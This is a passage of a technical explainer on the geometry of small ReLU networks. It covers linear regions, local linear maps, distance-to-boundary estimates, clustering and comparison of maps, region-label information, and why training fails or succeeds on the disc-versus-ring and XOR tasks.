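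Gaines and Bi found far slower growth when they trained small networks to sort points in the plane into three clusters and counted every region. With eight neurons per layer, networks with one, two and three hidden layers had 37, 135 and 275 regions on average. A single layer of 16 neurons can have up to 137 regions, and one of 24 can have up to 301. The number of regions depended mainly on the total number of neurons, and stacking them in layers gave no advantage.

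### How many neighbours a region has

Two linear regions are neighbours if they share a side, which means that exactly one neuron switches between them. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. For a network with two inputs, the average is therefore at most four.

The argument has a short version for two inputs. Start with an undivided plane and add the neurons' kink lines one at a time, beginning with the first layer. Suppose a new kink line crosses the existing ones at c points, which divide it into p pieces.

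1. Each piece splits one region in two, which adds p regions.
2. The pieces are themselves new sides between regions, and each crossing splits an old side in two. This adds p + c sides.
3. An open line has one more piece than it has crossings, and a ring has equally many. So c is never greater than p, and the number of new sides is at most twice the number of new regions.

The number of sides is therefore less than twice the number of regions. Each side belongs to two regions, so the average number of neighbours is below four. For a single layer of eight neurons in general position, the exact average is 128/37, or 3.46. The trained networks with three layers of eight neurons averaged 3.82 neighbours per region.

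Extra depth therefore adds regions without making the typical region more complicated. Individual regions can still have many more neighbours than the average. In three larger networks trained on real data, Gaines and Bi found that regions containing training points tended to have more neighbours than the rest, which they cannot fully explain.

### Smooth activation functions

Corners appear because the ReLU changes slope abruptly. A smooth activation function spreads the change over a band around the kink line, and the boundary turns gradually inside this band. The softplus function, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, is a smooth version of the ReLU with an adjustable sharpness β. Putting it into the three-neuron example, and changing the constant to keep the inner radius at 1, gives these boundaries:

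| Activation | Outer radius ÷ inner radius |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.155 |
| Softplus, β = 4 | 1.016 |
| Softplus, β = 2 | 1.002 |

Three softplus neurons with β = 2 produce a rounder curve than 23 ReLUs in a single layer could. This is because softplus is approximately ln 2/β + z/2 + βz²/8 for small z. In the sum of the three neurons, the terms in z cancel because the weight vectors sum to zero, and the squares add up to 3(x² + y²)/2. So the network approximately computes the squared distance from the centre.

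Tanh also has a cubic term when the bias is not zero. For three evenly spaced neurons with the same bias, this term usually makes the boundary more like a rounded triangle.

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) uses the same kind of expansion to show that four neurons with a smooth activation can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy. The approximation is good only while the neurons' inputs are small, so higher accuracy requires smaller input weights and larger output weights to compensate.

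Hashimoto, Naito and Naito (2023), in *Neural Polytopes*, fitted networks without biases to points on a circle, using the activation |z|ᵖ and varying p continuously. At p = 1, a single layer of n neurons produced a regular polygon with 2n sides for every n from 2 to 7. No neurons are wasted when n is even, because |z| is already symmetric about the kink line. With two neurons, raising p above 1 rounded the corners of the square until the boundary became an exact circle at p = 2. At larger values of p, the boundary became a square again.

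### Units that multiply

When p = 2, each neuron squares its input, so the network can compute x² + y² exactly. A bilinear layer generalizes this by having each unit multiply two linear functions of the input, (w·**x**)(v·**x**), with no other activation function.

A single unit that computes the product (**w**·**x**)(**v**·**x**) can't produce a closed boundary. Its output is zero on the lines **w**·**x** = 0 and **v**·**x** = 0, and its other level sets are hyperbolas, or pairs of parallel lines if **w** and **v** are parallel. Two units are enough for a circle of radius r centered at the origin, because one can compute x² and the other y², which gives the exact score r² − x² − y².

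Fan, Cong and Wang (2017), in *A New Type of Neurons for Machine Learning*, made a single neuron sufficient by adding a weighted sum of squares to the product:

(w·**x** + b₁)(v·**x** + b₂) + s₁x² + s₂y² + c

This neuron has nine adjustable numbers, against 13 for three ReLU neurons and their readout. Setting w and v to zero, s₁ and s₂ to −1, and c to r² gives the circle. Fan and colleagues trained one such neuron on two concentric rings, and it separated them perfectly. The experiment was a small pilot, but the formula shows that the neuron can represent a circle exactly.

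Bilinear layers are also easier to read than ReLU layers. Any weighted sum of their outputs has the form **x**ᵀA**x**, where A is a symmetric matrix, and *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) gives the standard way to take it apart:

**x**ᵀA**x** = λ₁(v₁·**x**)² + λ₂(v₂·**x**)² + …

The vectors vᵢ are the eigenvectors of A, which are perpendicular to each other, and the λᵢ are its eigenvalues. With two inputs, the boundary is a circle if the eigenvalues are equal, an ellipse if they are unequal but have the same sign, and a hyperbola if they have opposite signs. One can therefore identify the type of boundary from the weights alone. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) applies the method to images of digits. For the digit 5, the first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues respond to the top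 horizontal stroke at slightly different positions.

The curve a quadratic neuron learns can depend on its starting weights. In *Efficient Vectorized Backpropagation Algorithms for Training Feedforward Networks Composed of Quadratic Neurons* (2023), a single neuron solved XOR with a hyperbola when its matrix of quadratic weights started from random values, and with an ellipse when the matrix started as the identity. *On Expressivity and Trainability of Quadratic Networks* (2021) warns that training is more likely to collapse in larger networks of quadratic neurons than in networks of ordinary neurons, and proposes a special training procedure to stabilise it.

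## Reading the boundary from local linear maps

The table for the three-neuron example lists the score in every linear region. A trained network with a few dozen neurons can have hundreds of regions, and an image classifier has far too many to list. But finding the row for any single input takes little computation. The row contains the gradient and constant of the score around that input, which together are the network's local linear map, and the limits within which the map holds.

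### Computing one map

1. Run the input through the network and record the activation pattern.
2. Replace each ReLU by a multiplication, by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. (For a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number called the leak, use the leak instead of 0.)
3. Only weighted sums are left. Multiply them out into a single gradient and a single constant.
4. Do the same for the sum that goes into each neuron. This sum has to stay positive for a neuron that is on and negative for one that is off, which gives one linear inequality per neuron. The region is the set of points that satisfy all of them.

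Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write this out for any depth. For L hidden layers, the gradient is a product of matrices:

gradient = v D_L W_L … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

Wᵢ contains the input weights of layer i, and v contains the output weights. Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer i that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The constant is the score at the input minus the dot product of the gradient and the input. Network training software can compute gradients, so in practice steps 2 and 3 take one line of code.

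At the point (0.5, 0.1) in the three-neuron example, the sums u₁·**x**, u₂·**x** and u₃·**x** are 0.5, −0.16 and −0.34. Only neuron 1 is on, so the score is 1 − x, with gradient (−1, 0) and constant 1. This formula holds where u₁·**x** > 0, u₂·**x** < 0 and u₃·**x** < 0. The first inequality follows from the other two because u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 0, and those two bound the wedge from −30° to 30°.

At (0.3, 0.5), which lies at an angle of about 59°, the sums are 0.3, 0.28 and −0.58. Neurons 1 and 2 are on, so the score is 1 − 0.5x − 0.866y.

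Each map gives one straight line, x = 1 for the first point and 0.5x + 0.866y = 1 for the second. The inequalities show where a map stops being valid, but not which way the boundary turns there. Getting the hexagon requires all six maps, each restricted to its own wedge.

Sattelberg and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a network for XOR, with inputs of −1 and 1:

score(x, y) = ReLU(x + y + 2) − 2 ReLU(x + y) − 1

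The paper prints the first bias as 1, but that value gives the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) a score of 0 instead of the stated 1. A bias of 2 reproduces all four stated outputs. The two kink lines are parallel, so there are three regions instead of four. No input turns on only the second neuron, because x + y would have to be both above 0 and below −2. From the lower left to the upper right, the three maps are −1, 1 + x + y and 1 − x − y. The last two are zero along x + y = −1 and x + y = 1, respectively, and the strip between these lines contains the two positive points.

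### Distance to the boundary

If a score is linear, the distance from a point to the line where the score is zero is the absolute value of the score at that point divided by the length of the gradient. Applied to a local linear map, this gives a quick estimate of how close an input is to the decision boundary. The estimate is reliable only when the nearest boundary point lies in the same region as the input.

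Croce and colleagues test whether the estimated distance to the decision boundary is exact by comparing it with the distance to the nearest kink line. If the estimate is smaller, it is exact, because a circle of that radius around the input fits inside the region where the local linear map applies. If the kink line is nearer, the decision boundary is still at least as far away as the kink line.

The following table applies the test to the three-neuron example. The last row uses the version with biases of −0.5.

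| Point | Biases | Estimate | Nearest kink line | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | none | 0.5 | 1.5 |

At (0.8, 0) the test confirms the estimate. At (0.5, 0) the estimate is also correct, but the test guarantees only that the boundary is at least 0.25 away. With zero biases, the estimate is correct everywhere inside the hexagon, because the score there is the smallest of six linear functions, each of which gives the distance to the line through one edge.

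Outside the hexagon, the estimate can be too short near the corners. The point (2, 1) is at distance 1 from the line x = 1, but the nearest point on that line, (1, 1), lies in the next wedge, where the boundary follows a different line. The nearest point on the actual boundary is the corner at (1, 0.577), which is farther away. For this hexagon, the estimate is never more than 13% too short.

The last row shows a worse failure. At the centre, all three neurons are off, so the gradient is zero and the local map has no boundary. The true boundary is 1.5 away, but the test guarantees a distance of only 0.5.

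In ordinary trained networks, the regions are so small that the guaranteed minimum is of little use. Croce and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training loss that pushes both the kink surfaces and the decision boundary away from the training points. On some data sets, this made the estimate provably exact for up to 99% of test points. For an arbitrary network, computing the exact distance is NP-hard, so probably no method is always fast.

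### Smooth activation functions

With a smooth activation function, the gradient changes continuously and there are no linear regions. A gradient and a constant can still be computed at any input, but they give only a first-order Taylor approximation of the network. Its error generally grows with the square of the distance from that input.

The softplus version of the three-neuron example with β = 2 has a boundary that is almost exactly a circle of radius 1. At (0.9, 0), the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.104 and the true distance is 0.1. At (0.5, 0), the estimate is 0.70 and the true distance is 0.5, which the ReLU version gives exactly. So a local map of a smooth network is useful near the boundary but can be inaccurate farther away.

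In large networks, exact linearity may matter less than how quickly the linear maps change. *Characterization of local linearity in deep learning CT denoising networks* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that remove noise from CT scans. In a ReLU network, changing a lesion in the image by less than a millionth of the X-ray attenuation of bone was enough to switch a neuron and leave the linear region, but many neighbouring regions had nearly the same map.

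To count how many maps were needed, they laid a grid over a range of lesion features, such as size and contrast, and computed the map at its centre. They then found the grid point where this map predicted the network's output worst, computed a new map there, and repeated this until the error was below a threshold everywhere. A small number of maps was enough, and the number was similar when they replaced the ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. A transformer needed more maps, as did networks trained to remove more noise.

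### Plotting the maps as points

A local linear map for two inputs consists of three numbers, the two components of the gradient and the constant, so one can plot it as a point in three dimensions. Sattelberg and colleagues did this for whole networks, plotting the map at each input on a grid.

The three-neuron example gives six points, one for each edge of the boundary. All have a constant of 1, and their gradients form a regular hexagon. With biases of −d there is a seventh point in the middle, because the gradient is zero where all the neurons are off. Sattelberg found the same arrangement, a central point with a hexagon around it, in a trained network with three neurons and in one with three layers of eight neurons. The larger network had many near-duplicate maps, which formed ten clusters.

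An image classifier's local linear map has too many numbers to plot as a point, but one can display its gradient as a picture with one value per pixel. Sattelberg did this for networks trained on MNIST. In networks with one hidden layer, the gradient for each digit looked like a blurred image of that digit, much as in a linear classifier. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, the gradient was nonzero only where there was ink.

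The pictures also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients of the loss into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gave smooth pictures, while AdamW, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight, gave jagged ones.

Sattelberg also used the gradients' covariance matrix to find the directions in which they vary most. On MNIST, one direction dominated in the networks with a single hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a single direction explained much less of the output. The method would find no dominant direction in the three-neuron example, whose gradients point equally in six directions.

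### Replacing many maps with a few

If many maps are nearly the same, a few averages might replace them all. The k-means algorithm sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, k, and represents each cluster by its average. To see how this affects the boundary in the three-neuron example, suppose the six maps have equal weight and each input uses the average map of its wedge's cluster.

| Clusters | Wedges per cluster | Boundary |
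|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | Regular hexagon |
| 3 | 2 | Equilateral triangle, with corners twice as far out as the midpoints of its sides |
| 2 | 3 | Two parallel lines |
| 1 | 6 | None: every point counts as inside |

With one cluster, the gradients cancel and the average score is always 1. Two clusters give an open strip, and three is the minimum for a closed boundary.

In 2020, Sattelberg and colleagues ran this test on four networks trained on MNIST. These were a dense network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, a small convolutional network, and two much deeper networks that were widely used at the time, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. For each of the ten outputs, they clustered the maps at the 60,000 training images. For each test image, they then replaced the network's own map with the average of the cluster closest to it. The table gives the percentage of the 10,000 test images classified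 correctly.

| Clusters per output | Dense | Convolutional | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 9.7 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 96.6 | 81.7 |
| 100 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 84.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 97.0 | 89.8 |
| 10,000 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Original network | 96.0 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 |

With one cluster per output, the result is an ordinary linear classifier. The dense network kept most of its accuracy, which suggests that it was already close to linear. Inception fell to chance accuracy, as the three-neuron example would, but recovered to 96.6% with ten clusters.

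Classifying the digits still takes more than ten linear maps. The original network has to process every test image, because the choice of cluster depends on the network's gradient at that image. The cluster is also selected separately for each of the ten outputs, so ten clusters per output allow up to 10¹⁰ combinations. A description of the three-neuron example likewise needs both the maps and the wedges in which they apply. The experiment shows that the maps can be much coarser than the network's own, but it does not give a smaller network that works alone, and Sattelberg and colleagues say they have no method for building one.

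Sattelberg's dissertation repeated the test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two optimisers. Clustering preserved most of the accuracy of the networks with one hidden layer, and of the convolutional networks that learned MNIST from scratch with SGD. It worked much worse for the other networks, including the same architectures trained with AdamW. Sattelberg suggests that AdamW may have shrunk unneeded weights less strongly, leaving more irrelevant ReLU switches. The earlier result therefore depends on an easy data set and on how the networks were trained.

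### Comparing two networks through their maps

Two networks can compute similar functions with completely different weights, or even different numbers of layers. But their local maps always have the same format, so we can compare the maps directly.

Sattelberg and colleagues put the maps of two networks at the same inputs into matrices C₁ and C₂, with one row per input. They used least-squares regression to find the matrix M that makes C₁M as close as possible to C₂. If the rows of C₁M classify images nearly as well as those of C₂, a single linear transformation turns the first network's maps into usable substitutes for the second's.

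On XOR, the maps of two trained networks looked like rotated copies of each other, and the regression matched them closely. For the four MNIST networks, accuracy after the transformation was lowest from Inception to the dense network (88.7%) and highest from ResNet to Inception (98.4%).

Sattelberg and colleagues see this as a sign that the networks solve the problem in similar ways, but warn that some agreement is expected because all four learned the same task with the same loss. M is also very flexible. For MNIST, a map has 785 numbers per output, so each output has its own M with 616,225 entries.

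High accuracy after the regression also does not show that the regression has reproduced the second network's boundary. Suppose that C₁ comes from the three-neuron example, C₂ comes from a copy turned by 30°, and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. Each wedge of the original overlaps two wedges of the copy equally, and their gradients point 30° to either side of the original gradient. M can at best match the average of these two gradients, which points the same way as the original gradient and is 0.866 times as long.

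The result is the original hexagon enlarged by 15.5%, not the turned one. Both hexagons separate a disc of radius 1 from a ring that starts at radius 1.4, so accuracy would be 100% with either, even though the boundaries are different.

In the dissertation, Sattelberg tried other measures of similarity. The average squared distance between maps was uninformative because it was similar for almost all the nonlinear networks. Centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that is unaffected by rotations and changes of scale, agreed better with the regression results. The score for the two hexagons is 0.75, so it is sensitive to the different positions of their corners.

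By this measure, networks with one hidden layer resembled linear classifiers, and convolutional networks trained with SGD resembled each other. Networks trained with different optimisers usually had dissimilar maps even when their accuracy was almost the same.

### How much the region alone reveals about the class

The methods so far use the linear maps and treat the regions mainly as the places where each map applies. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) instead labels each region with a number and measures how much information that label gives about the class of a point in the region.

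The measure is mutual information, in bits. If Y is the class and Π the region label, it is

I(Y; Π) = Σ p(y, π) log₂ [ p(y, π) / (p(y) p(π)) ]

where the sum is over all combinations of class and region, and the probabilities are the shares of data points in each. It is zero if every region contains the same mix of classes. Its largest possible value is the uncertainty about the class before one knows the region, written H(Y), and it reaches this value if every region contains only one class.

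In the three-neuron example, each wedge contains the same share of the disc and of the ring, so the region label gives no information about the class, and I(Y; Π) is 0 bits. The network can still classify every point correctly because all the information about the class is in the point's position within its wedge, which the local map turns into a score.

The second-layer neuron ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃) has the hexagon as its kink line. It is on inside the hexagon and off outside, so adding it makes the region label determine the class. With equally many points in the disc and the ring, I(Y; Π) rises from 0 to 1 bit. In the paper's trained networks, the information in the region label similarly increased from layer to layer on all three data sets.

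One of these data sets combines several standard two-dimensional problems. It has 10,000 points in seven classes: two interlocking moons, two concentric circles around them and three round blobs outside. H(Y) is 2.64 bits. The paper reports the information measured on 2,000 points kept out of training, for networks of six sizes with five training runs per size.

| Hidden layers | Regions that contain test points | Information in the region label, in bits |
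|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 5 neurons | 59 | 1.95 |
| 5 layers of 5 | 108 | 2.26 |
| 3 layers of 9 | 128 | 2.19 |
| 5 layers of 9 | 294 | 2.55 |
| 3 layers of 25 | 607 | 2.54 |
| 5 layers of 25 | 822 | 2.62 |

The smallest network classified 97.9% of the test points correctly, though its region labels contained only about three quarters of the available information. It must therefore also have used positions within regions, as in the three-neuron example.

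The values near the maximum are harder to interpret, because small regions predict the class even if the network has learned nothing. Hundreds of small random tiles would predict it similarly well, since most would contain points of only one class. If every test point has its own region, the estimate equals H(Y) for any network.

The paper tested this by training networks on shuffled labels, which have no connection to the points' positions. It also merged regions with nearly equal maps to see whether this removed the spurious information. It treated two regions as equal if the same neurons of the last hidden layer were on and the gradients of that layer's outputs differed by no more than 30% of their average size. The comparison ignored the maps' constant terms.

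| Network | Training labels | Test accuracy | Bits before merging | Bits after merging | Regions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 5 | True | 97.9% | 1.95 | 1.83 | 76.5% |
| 3 layers of 5 | Shuffled | 19.6% | 1.41 | 1.10 | 65.6% |
| 3 layers of 25 | True | 99.5% | 2.54 | 2.36 | 37.7% |
| 3 layers of 25 | Shuffled | 15.9% | 2.43 | 2.33 | 64.5% |

Merging widened the gap between true and shuffled labels from 0.54 to 0.73 bits for the small network, but narrowed it from 0.10 to 0.03 bits for the larger one. With a gap of 0.03 bits, the measure could barely distinguish a network that classified almost every point correctly from one that was guessing.

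The larger network's maps were much more repetitive after training on the true labels, with 38% of the regions left after merging instead of 65%. The difference was reversed in the small network, so the share of regions that can be merged is not a reliable sign of learning either.

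## How training finds the shape, and how often it fails

Three neurons can enclose a disc, but training has to reach such a boundary in small steps from random weights. Sattelberg measured how often training succeeds on the circle-versus-annulus task, using networks with a single hidden layer of three neurons.

Each network trained on 500 points from the disc and 500 from the ring, for up to 1,000 passes through the data. The optimiser was Adam, with a learning rate of 0.01. Sattelberg varied the loss function, the leak, the batch size (the number of points used for each update) and whether the coordinates were rescaled to a standard deviation of one, and trained 100 networks with each of the 36 combinations. A network counted as successful if it classified at least 95% of the points correctly.

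Of all 3,600 networks, 62% succeeded. Successes ranged from 29 out of 100 in the worst setting to 94 out of 100 in the best. The table gives the average success rate for each choice.

| Choice | Value | Average successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0 (ordinary ReLU) | 49 |
| | 0.01 | 70 |
| | 0.1 | 68 |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | 67 |
| | Squared error | 57 |
| Batch size | 10 | 77 |
| | 100 | 62 |
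| | 1,000 | 48 |
| Coordinates | Rescaled | 66 |
| | Not rescaled | 59 |

Averaging the individual settings by leak and batch size shows that the leak helped most when the batches were small.

| Leak | Batches of 10 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 50 | 41 |
| 0.01 | 87 | 71 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 88 | 66 | 52 |

Small batches had the advantage of more updates. One pass through the data gives 100 updates with batches of 10 but only one with a batch of 1,000. The large-batch networks therefore had at most 1,000 updates, compared with 100,000 for the others, and some may have needed longer training. The results for the two loss functions also suggest this. Cross-entropy and squared error did almost equally well with batches of 10 (77 and 76), but cross-entropy did better with batches of 1,000 (56 to 40), so squared error seems to have been slower rather than worse.

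### What counted as a success

The disc had a radius of 0.5, and the ring ran from 0.707 to 1. A perfect square just fits in the gap between them, but many trained networks produced slightly skewed quadrilaterals that cut into the disc or the ring. Sattelberg's explanation is that no small batch contains every point, so the weights keep moving around the best solution instead of settling on it.

A network can reach the 95% threshold despite such errors. A rectangle that is 10% too long and 10% too narrow cuts off 3.7% of the disc and barely touches the ring, so it still classifies about 98% of the points correctly. But the threshold rules out the simplest open boundaries. A convex region that contains the disc and extends to infinity must be at least as wide as the disc where it crosses the ring. It therefore includes about a fifth of the ring, which limits accuracy to about 90%.

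The dissertation describes the disc, the gap and the ring as equal in area, but with the stated radii the ring has twice the area of the disc. Equal areas would require an outer radius of 0.866. This does not change which polygons fit, but it made the training points twice as dense in the disc as in the ring, so cutting into the disc raised the loss more than cutting equally far into the ring.

### Neurons that are off everywhere

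A ReLU neuron can output zero at every training point. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls such a neuron inactive, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays that way.

The gradient for a neuron's input weights and bias is a sum over the training points where the neuron is on. The gradient for its output weight is a sum of terms proportional to the neuron's output. If the neuron is off at every training point, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent leaves its two input weights, bias and output weight unchanged. In the first hidden layer, changes to other neurons cannot turn it back on, because its inputs are the coordinates of the training points, which never change.

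With three neurons, losing one is fatal, because two cannot close a boundary.

Some neurons are inactive from the start, meaning they are off for every input in the data set. A neuron is less likely to be off for every input than for a single one, but one inactive neuron is enough to ruin a network of three. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) calculates the chance that a whole layer is off for one given input. With symmetric random weights and biases, each neuron is off with probability 1/2, so three neurons are all off with probability 1/8. This is harmless if they are on for other inputs.

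A common default is to draw all initial weights and biases uniformly from the same interval around zero. With this default, a neuron has a 13% chance of being off throughout a disc of radius 1, and there is a 34% chance that at least one of three neurons is. Rescaling Sattelberg's coordinates multiplies them by about 2.1, so more kink lines cross the data, and the two chances fall to 3% and 8%.

The experimental results are consistent with this. Rescaling raised the average number of successes from 42 to 56 for ordinary ReLUs, but made little difference for leaky ReLUs (68 and 70), which still learn when they are off.

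A leaky ReLU multiplies the gradient by the leak where the neuron is off, so the gradient is small but not zero and the neuron can recover. Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size, which may be why a leak of 0.01 worked as well as one of 0.1. A leaky ReLU equals (1 − leak)·ReLU(z) + leak·z, and in the three-neuron example the leak·z terms cancel. The boundary therefore keeps its hexagonal shape and only becomes larger, by 1% with a leak of 0.01 and by 11% with a leak of 0.1.

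Spare neurons are another remedy. If each neuron has a 13% chance of starting inactive, a layer of six has at least three active ones more than 99% of the time. Sattelberg found that networks with three hidden neurons learned four-input parity (XOR extended to four inputs) in about 2% of runs, and networks with six learned it in about 65%.

Inactive neurons cannot be the only cause of failure, since 12 or 13 of every 100 networks still failed when their neurons had a leak and training used the smallest batches. Some runs may have ended on a plateau. In one example from Sattelberg, the loss of a three-neuron network learning four-input parity stayed level for a long time, dropped, and levelled off again before the network reached a solution. A run that stops during such a plateau counts as a failure even if it would have succeeded with more training.

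### The same problem on a line

To follow training exactly, it helps to remove a dimension. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, use three points on a line, with one class at 0 and the other at −1 and 1. Their network has two neurons and three trainable numbers, w, b and g:

score(x) = ReLU(wx + b) + ReLU(−wx + b) + g

Here a positive score means "outside". What training can do depends on how b compares with w.

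- **b ≤ −|w|.** Both neurons are off at all three points. Only g can still change, so all the points keep the same score. The best such score gives each point a probability of 2/3 of being outside, and the total loss can't fall below ln(27/4), or about 1.91. There is no way out of this region.
- **b > |w|.** Both neurons are on at all three points, and their outputs add up to the constant 2b. The points again have equal scores, but b can still change, and from some starting values the network escapes.
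- **|w| > |b|.** This region contains every perfect classifier. Once gradient descent enters it, the network either stays there or falls into the first region and is stuck.

A learning rate of at most |w|/2 guarantees that the network stays in the good region at the next step. If it never leaves, training with a constant learning rate moves the boundary to −1/2 and 1/2, halfway between the classes. The points where the two neurons switch both converge to 0, the middle of the enclosed class. The kink lines of the three-neuron example likewise all pass through the centre.

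Setting the two weights to w and −w builds in part of the solution, because the weights must have opposite signs in any perfect classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also study a version in which the two weights are independent. In that version, training can leave the good region even with infinitesimally small steps, and the proof that it succeeds covers only starting points close enough to the solution.

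They then trained networks with 16 hidden neurons to tell handwritten threes from fives, using gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. The network fitted the data in 23 of 30 runs, and in the other seven every hidden neuron ended up inactive. Extra width therefore doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, at least when the steps can be large enough to deactivate a whole layer.

### Small initial weights and straight boundaries

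The size of the initial weights affects which boundary training finds, even when every run succeeds. Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, trained 100 leaky ReLU neurons on points in the plane that a straight line can separate. The boundary was almost straight when the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, and visibly bent when the standard deviation was 30.

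In the network with small initial weights, the neurons had gathered into two tight clusters, one for each sign of the output weight. If **w** and **u** are the weight vectors at the centres of the positive and negative clusters, the score is approximately proportional to

LeakyReLU(**w**·**x**) − LeakyReLU(**u**·**x**)

The leaky ReLU always increases with its input, so this difference is positive exactly when **w**·**x** is greater than **u**·**x**. The boundary is therefore a straight line, although the score is not linear. If each neuron lies within distance r of its cluster's centre, the network classifies points the same way as the linear classifier, except possibly in a thin double wedge around the line, where |(**w** − **u**)·**x**| < 2r|**x**|.

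The argument fails for the ordinary ReLU because both terms are zero wherever **w**·**x** and **u**·**x** are both negative, so the score doesn't indicate a class there.

Sarussi and colleagues prove that, with fixed output weights and classes that a line can separate, stochastic gradient descent reaches an arbitrarily low loss from initial weights of any size. Their theorem on clustering also requires that, from some point in training onward, all neurons with the same output sign agree on the class of every training point, so they do not prove that small initial weights always lead to clusters.

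### Why neurons line up early

While the weights are tiny, the score is close to zero everywhere, so every training point affects the loss about equally strongly. Each neuron then moves almost independently of the others, and one function describes where it goes:

G(**w**) = average over the training points of ½·y·ReLU(**w**·**x**)

Here y is 1 for points inside and −1 for points outside, and the bias is treated as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Neurons with positive output weights turn toward directions where G is large, and those with negative output weights turn toward directions where G is small. Neurons turn much faster than their weights grow, so by the time they affect the score, they point in only a few directions.

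*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves a version of this for general data, including classes that no line can separate. The neurons that reach the most extreme values of G outgrow the rest, and the number of directions they occupy doesn't depend on the network's width. A wide network at first behaves like one with a single neuron for each of these directions. The proof assumes initial weights close to zero, infinitesimally small training steps, a slightly smoothed ReLU and an odd number of inputs. The odd number is a technical requirement, which two coordinates plus the constant input satisfy.

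*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) gives a similar theorem for ordinary and leaky ReLUs. The theorem requires that G have no saddle points, and it excludes neurons that start almost exactly opposite to the direction they should turn. In this analysis, some ReLU neurons turn so far during this phase that they output zero at every training point and then never move again.

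For an ideal disc and ring, however, G has no preferred direction in the plane, because the data look the same from every side. The first neurons' directions depend on the initial weights and on chance irregularities in the sample. There is also no reason to expect the boundary to start as a particular line, unlike when a line separates the classes.

The ring's points lie farther from the centre than the other class's points, so G is never positive when the classes are the same size. Neurons with negative output weights should therefore grow at first, while those with positive output weights shrink. A network with only negative output weights has a convex inside region, as the task requires.

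Early alignment can also prevent a network from learning. Boursier and Flammarion take three points at roughly −1, 0 and 1 and train a network with squared error to output values close to 1, 0 and 1. Two neurons can fit these values exactly. But if the initial weights are small enough, all the active neurons with positive output weights line up in the same direction and act as one neuron that is on at all three points. The network then learns the best straight line through the data and stays there, even with infinitely many neurons.

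The positions are the same as in the classifier of Nguyen and colleagues, but the failure depends on all the target values being positive, which makes all three points pull the neurons in the same direction. A classifier has both positive and negative labels, so it won't necessarily fail this way. Still, the example shows that extra neurons help only if they keep pointing in different directions.

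### XOR and its four blocks of neurons

Theorists understand training on XOR better than on any other nonlinear boundary. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent learns XOR even when the points lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. Glasgow's earlier proof covered inputs of −1 and 1, which leave a gap between the classes.

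In the new setting, each input has d coordinates drawn from a normal distribution. The class depends only on whether the first two coordinates have the same sign, so the boundary is the two axes in the plane of those coordinates. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs without biases. Both layers train together, on fresh points at every step.

1. **The neurons align.** At first, the two relevant coordinates make up a tiny part of each neuron's weights. A neuron with a positive output weight has a component along the diagonal (1, −1), which grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.25η per step, where η is the learning rate. For a negative output weight, the growing component lies along (1, 1). The component along the other diagonal hardly grows.
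2. **Four blocks form.** Each diagonal has two ends, so the neurons sort themselves into four groups. Individual neurons grow at different rates, but the groups stay nearly equal in total strength.
3. **The blocks grow together.** The neurons now influence one another, so Braun and Imaizumi follow the strength of whole blocks instead of single neurons. Growth slows as the network becomes more confident.

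If N is the strength of each block, the network approximately computes

score = (N/√2)·(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

This equals √2·N times the distance to the nearest axis, with a positive sign where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs. Further growth makes the score steeper without moving the boundary. The balance between the blocks keeps the boundary on the axes. If the two positive blocks were 10% stronger than the negative ones, each half of the boundary would tilt by about 2.7°.

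The network can still misclassify points very close to the axes. The proof therefore bounds the average loss, and separately shows that the network almost certainly classifies correctly any point more than a fixed distance from both axes. The bound on the loss is an unknown constant times 1/√(ln ln d), where d is the number of inputs. This factor falls very slowly, from 0.73 at 600 inputs to 0.62 at a million. In a simulation with 600 inputs and 400 neurons, the network misclassified only points extremely close to the axes, so it performed much better than the bound suggests.

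The four blocks also appeared when the inputs were uniformly distributed. When the inputs varied more along one diagonal than the other, the network still found the boundary, but the neurons' directions were less orderly. Tsoy and Konstantinov also analyse late training on four symmetric clusters of data in an XOR pattern. Their result relies on an assumption about how a network of four neurons converges, which they checked only by experiment.

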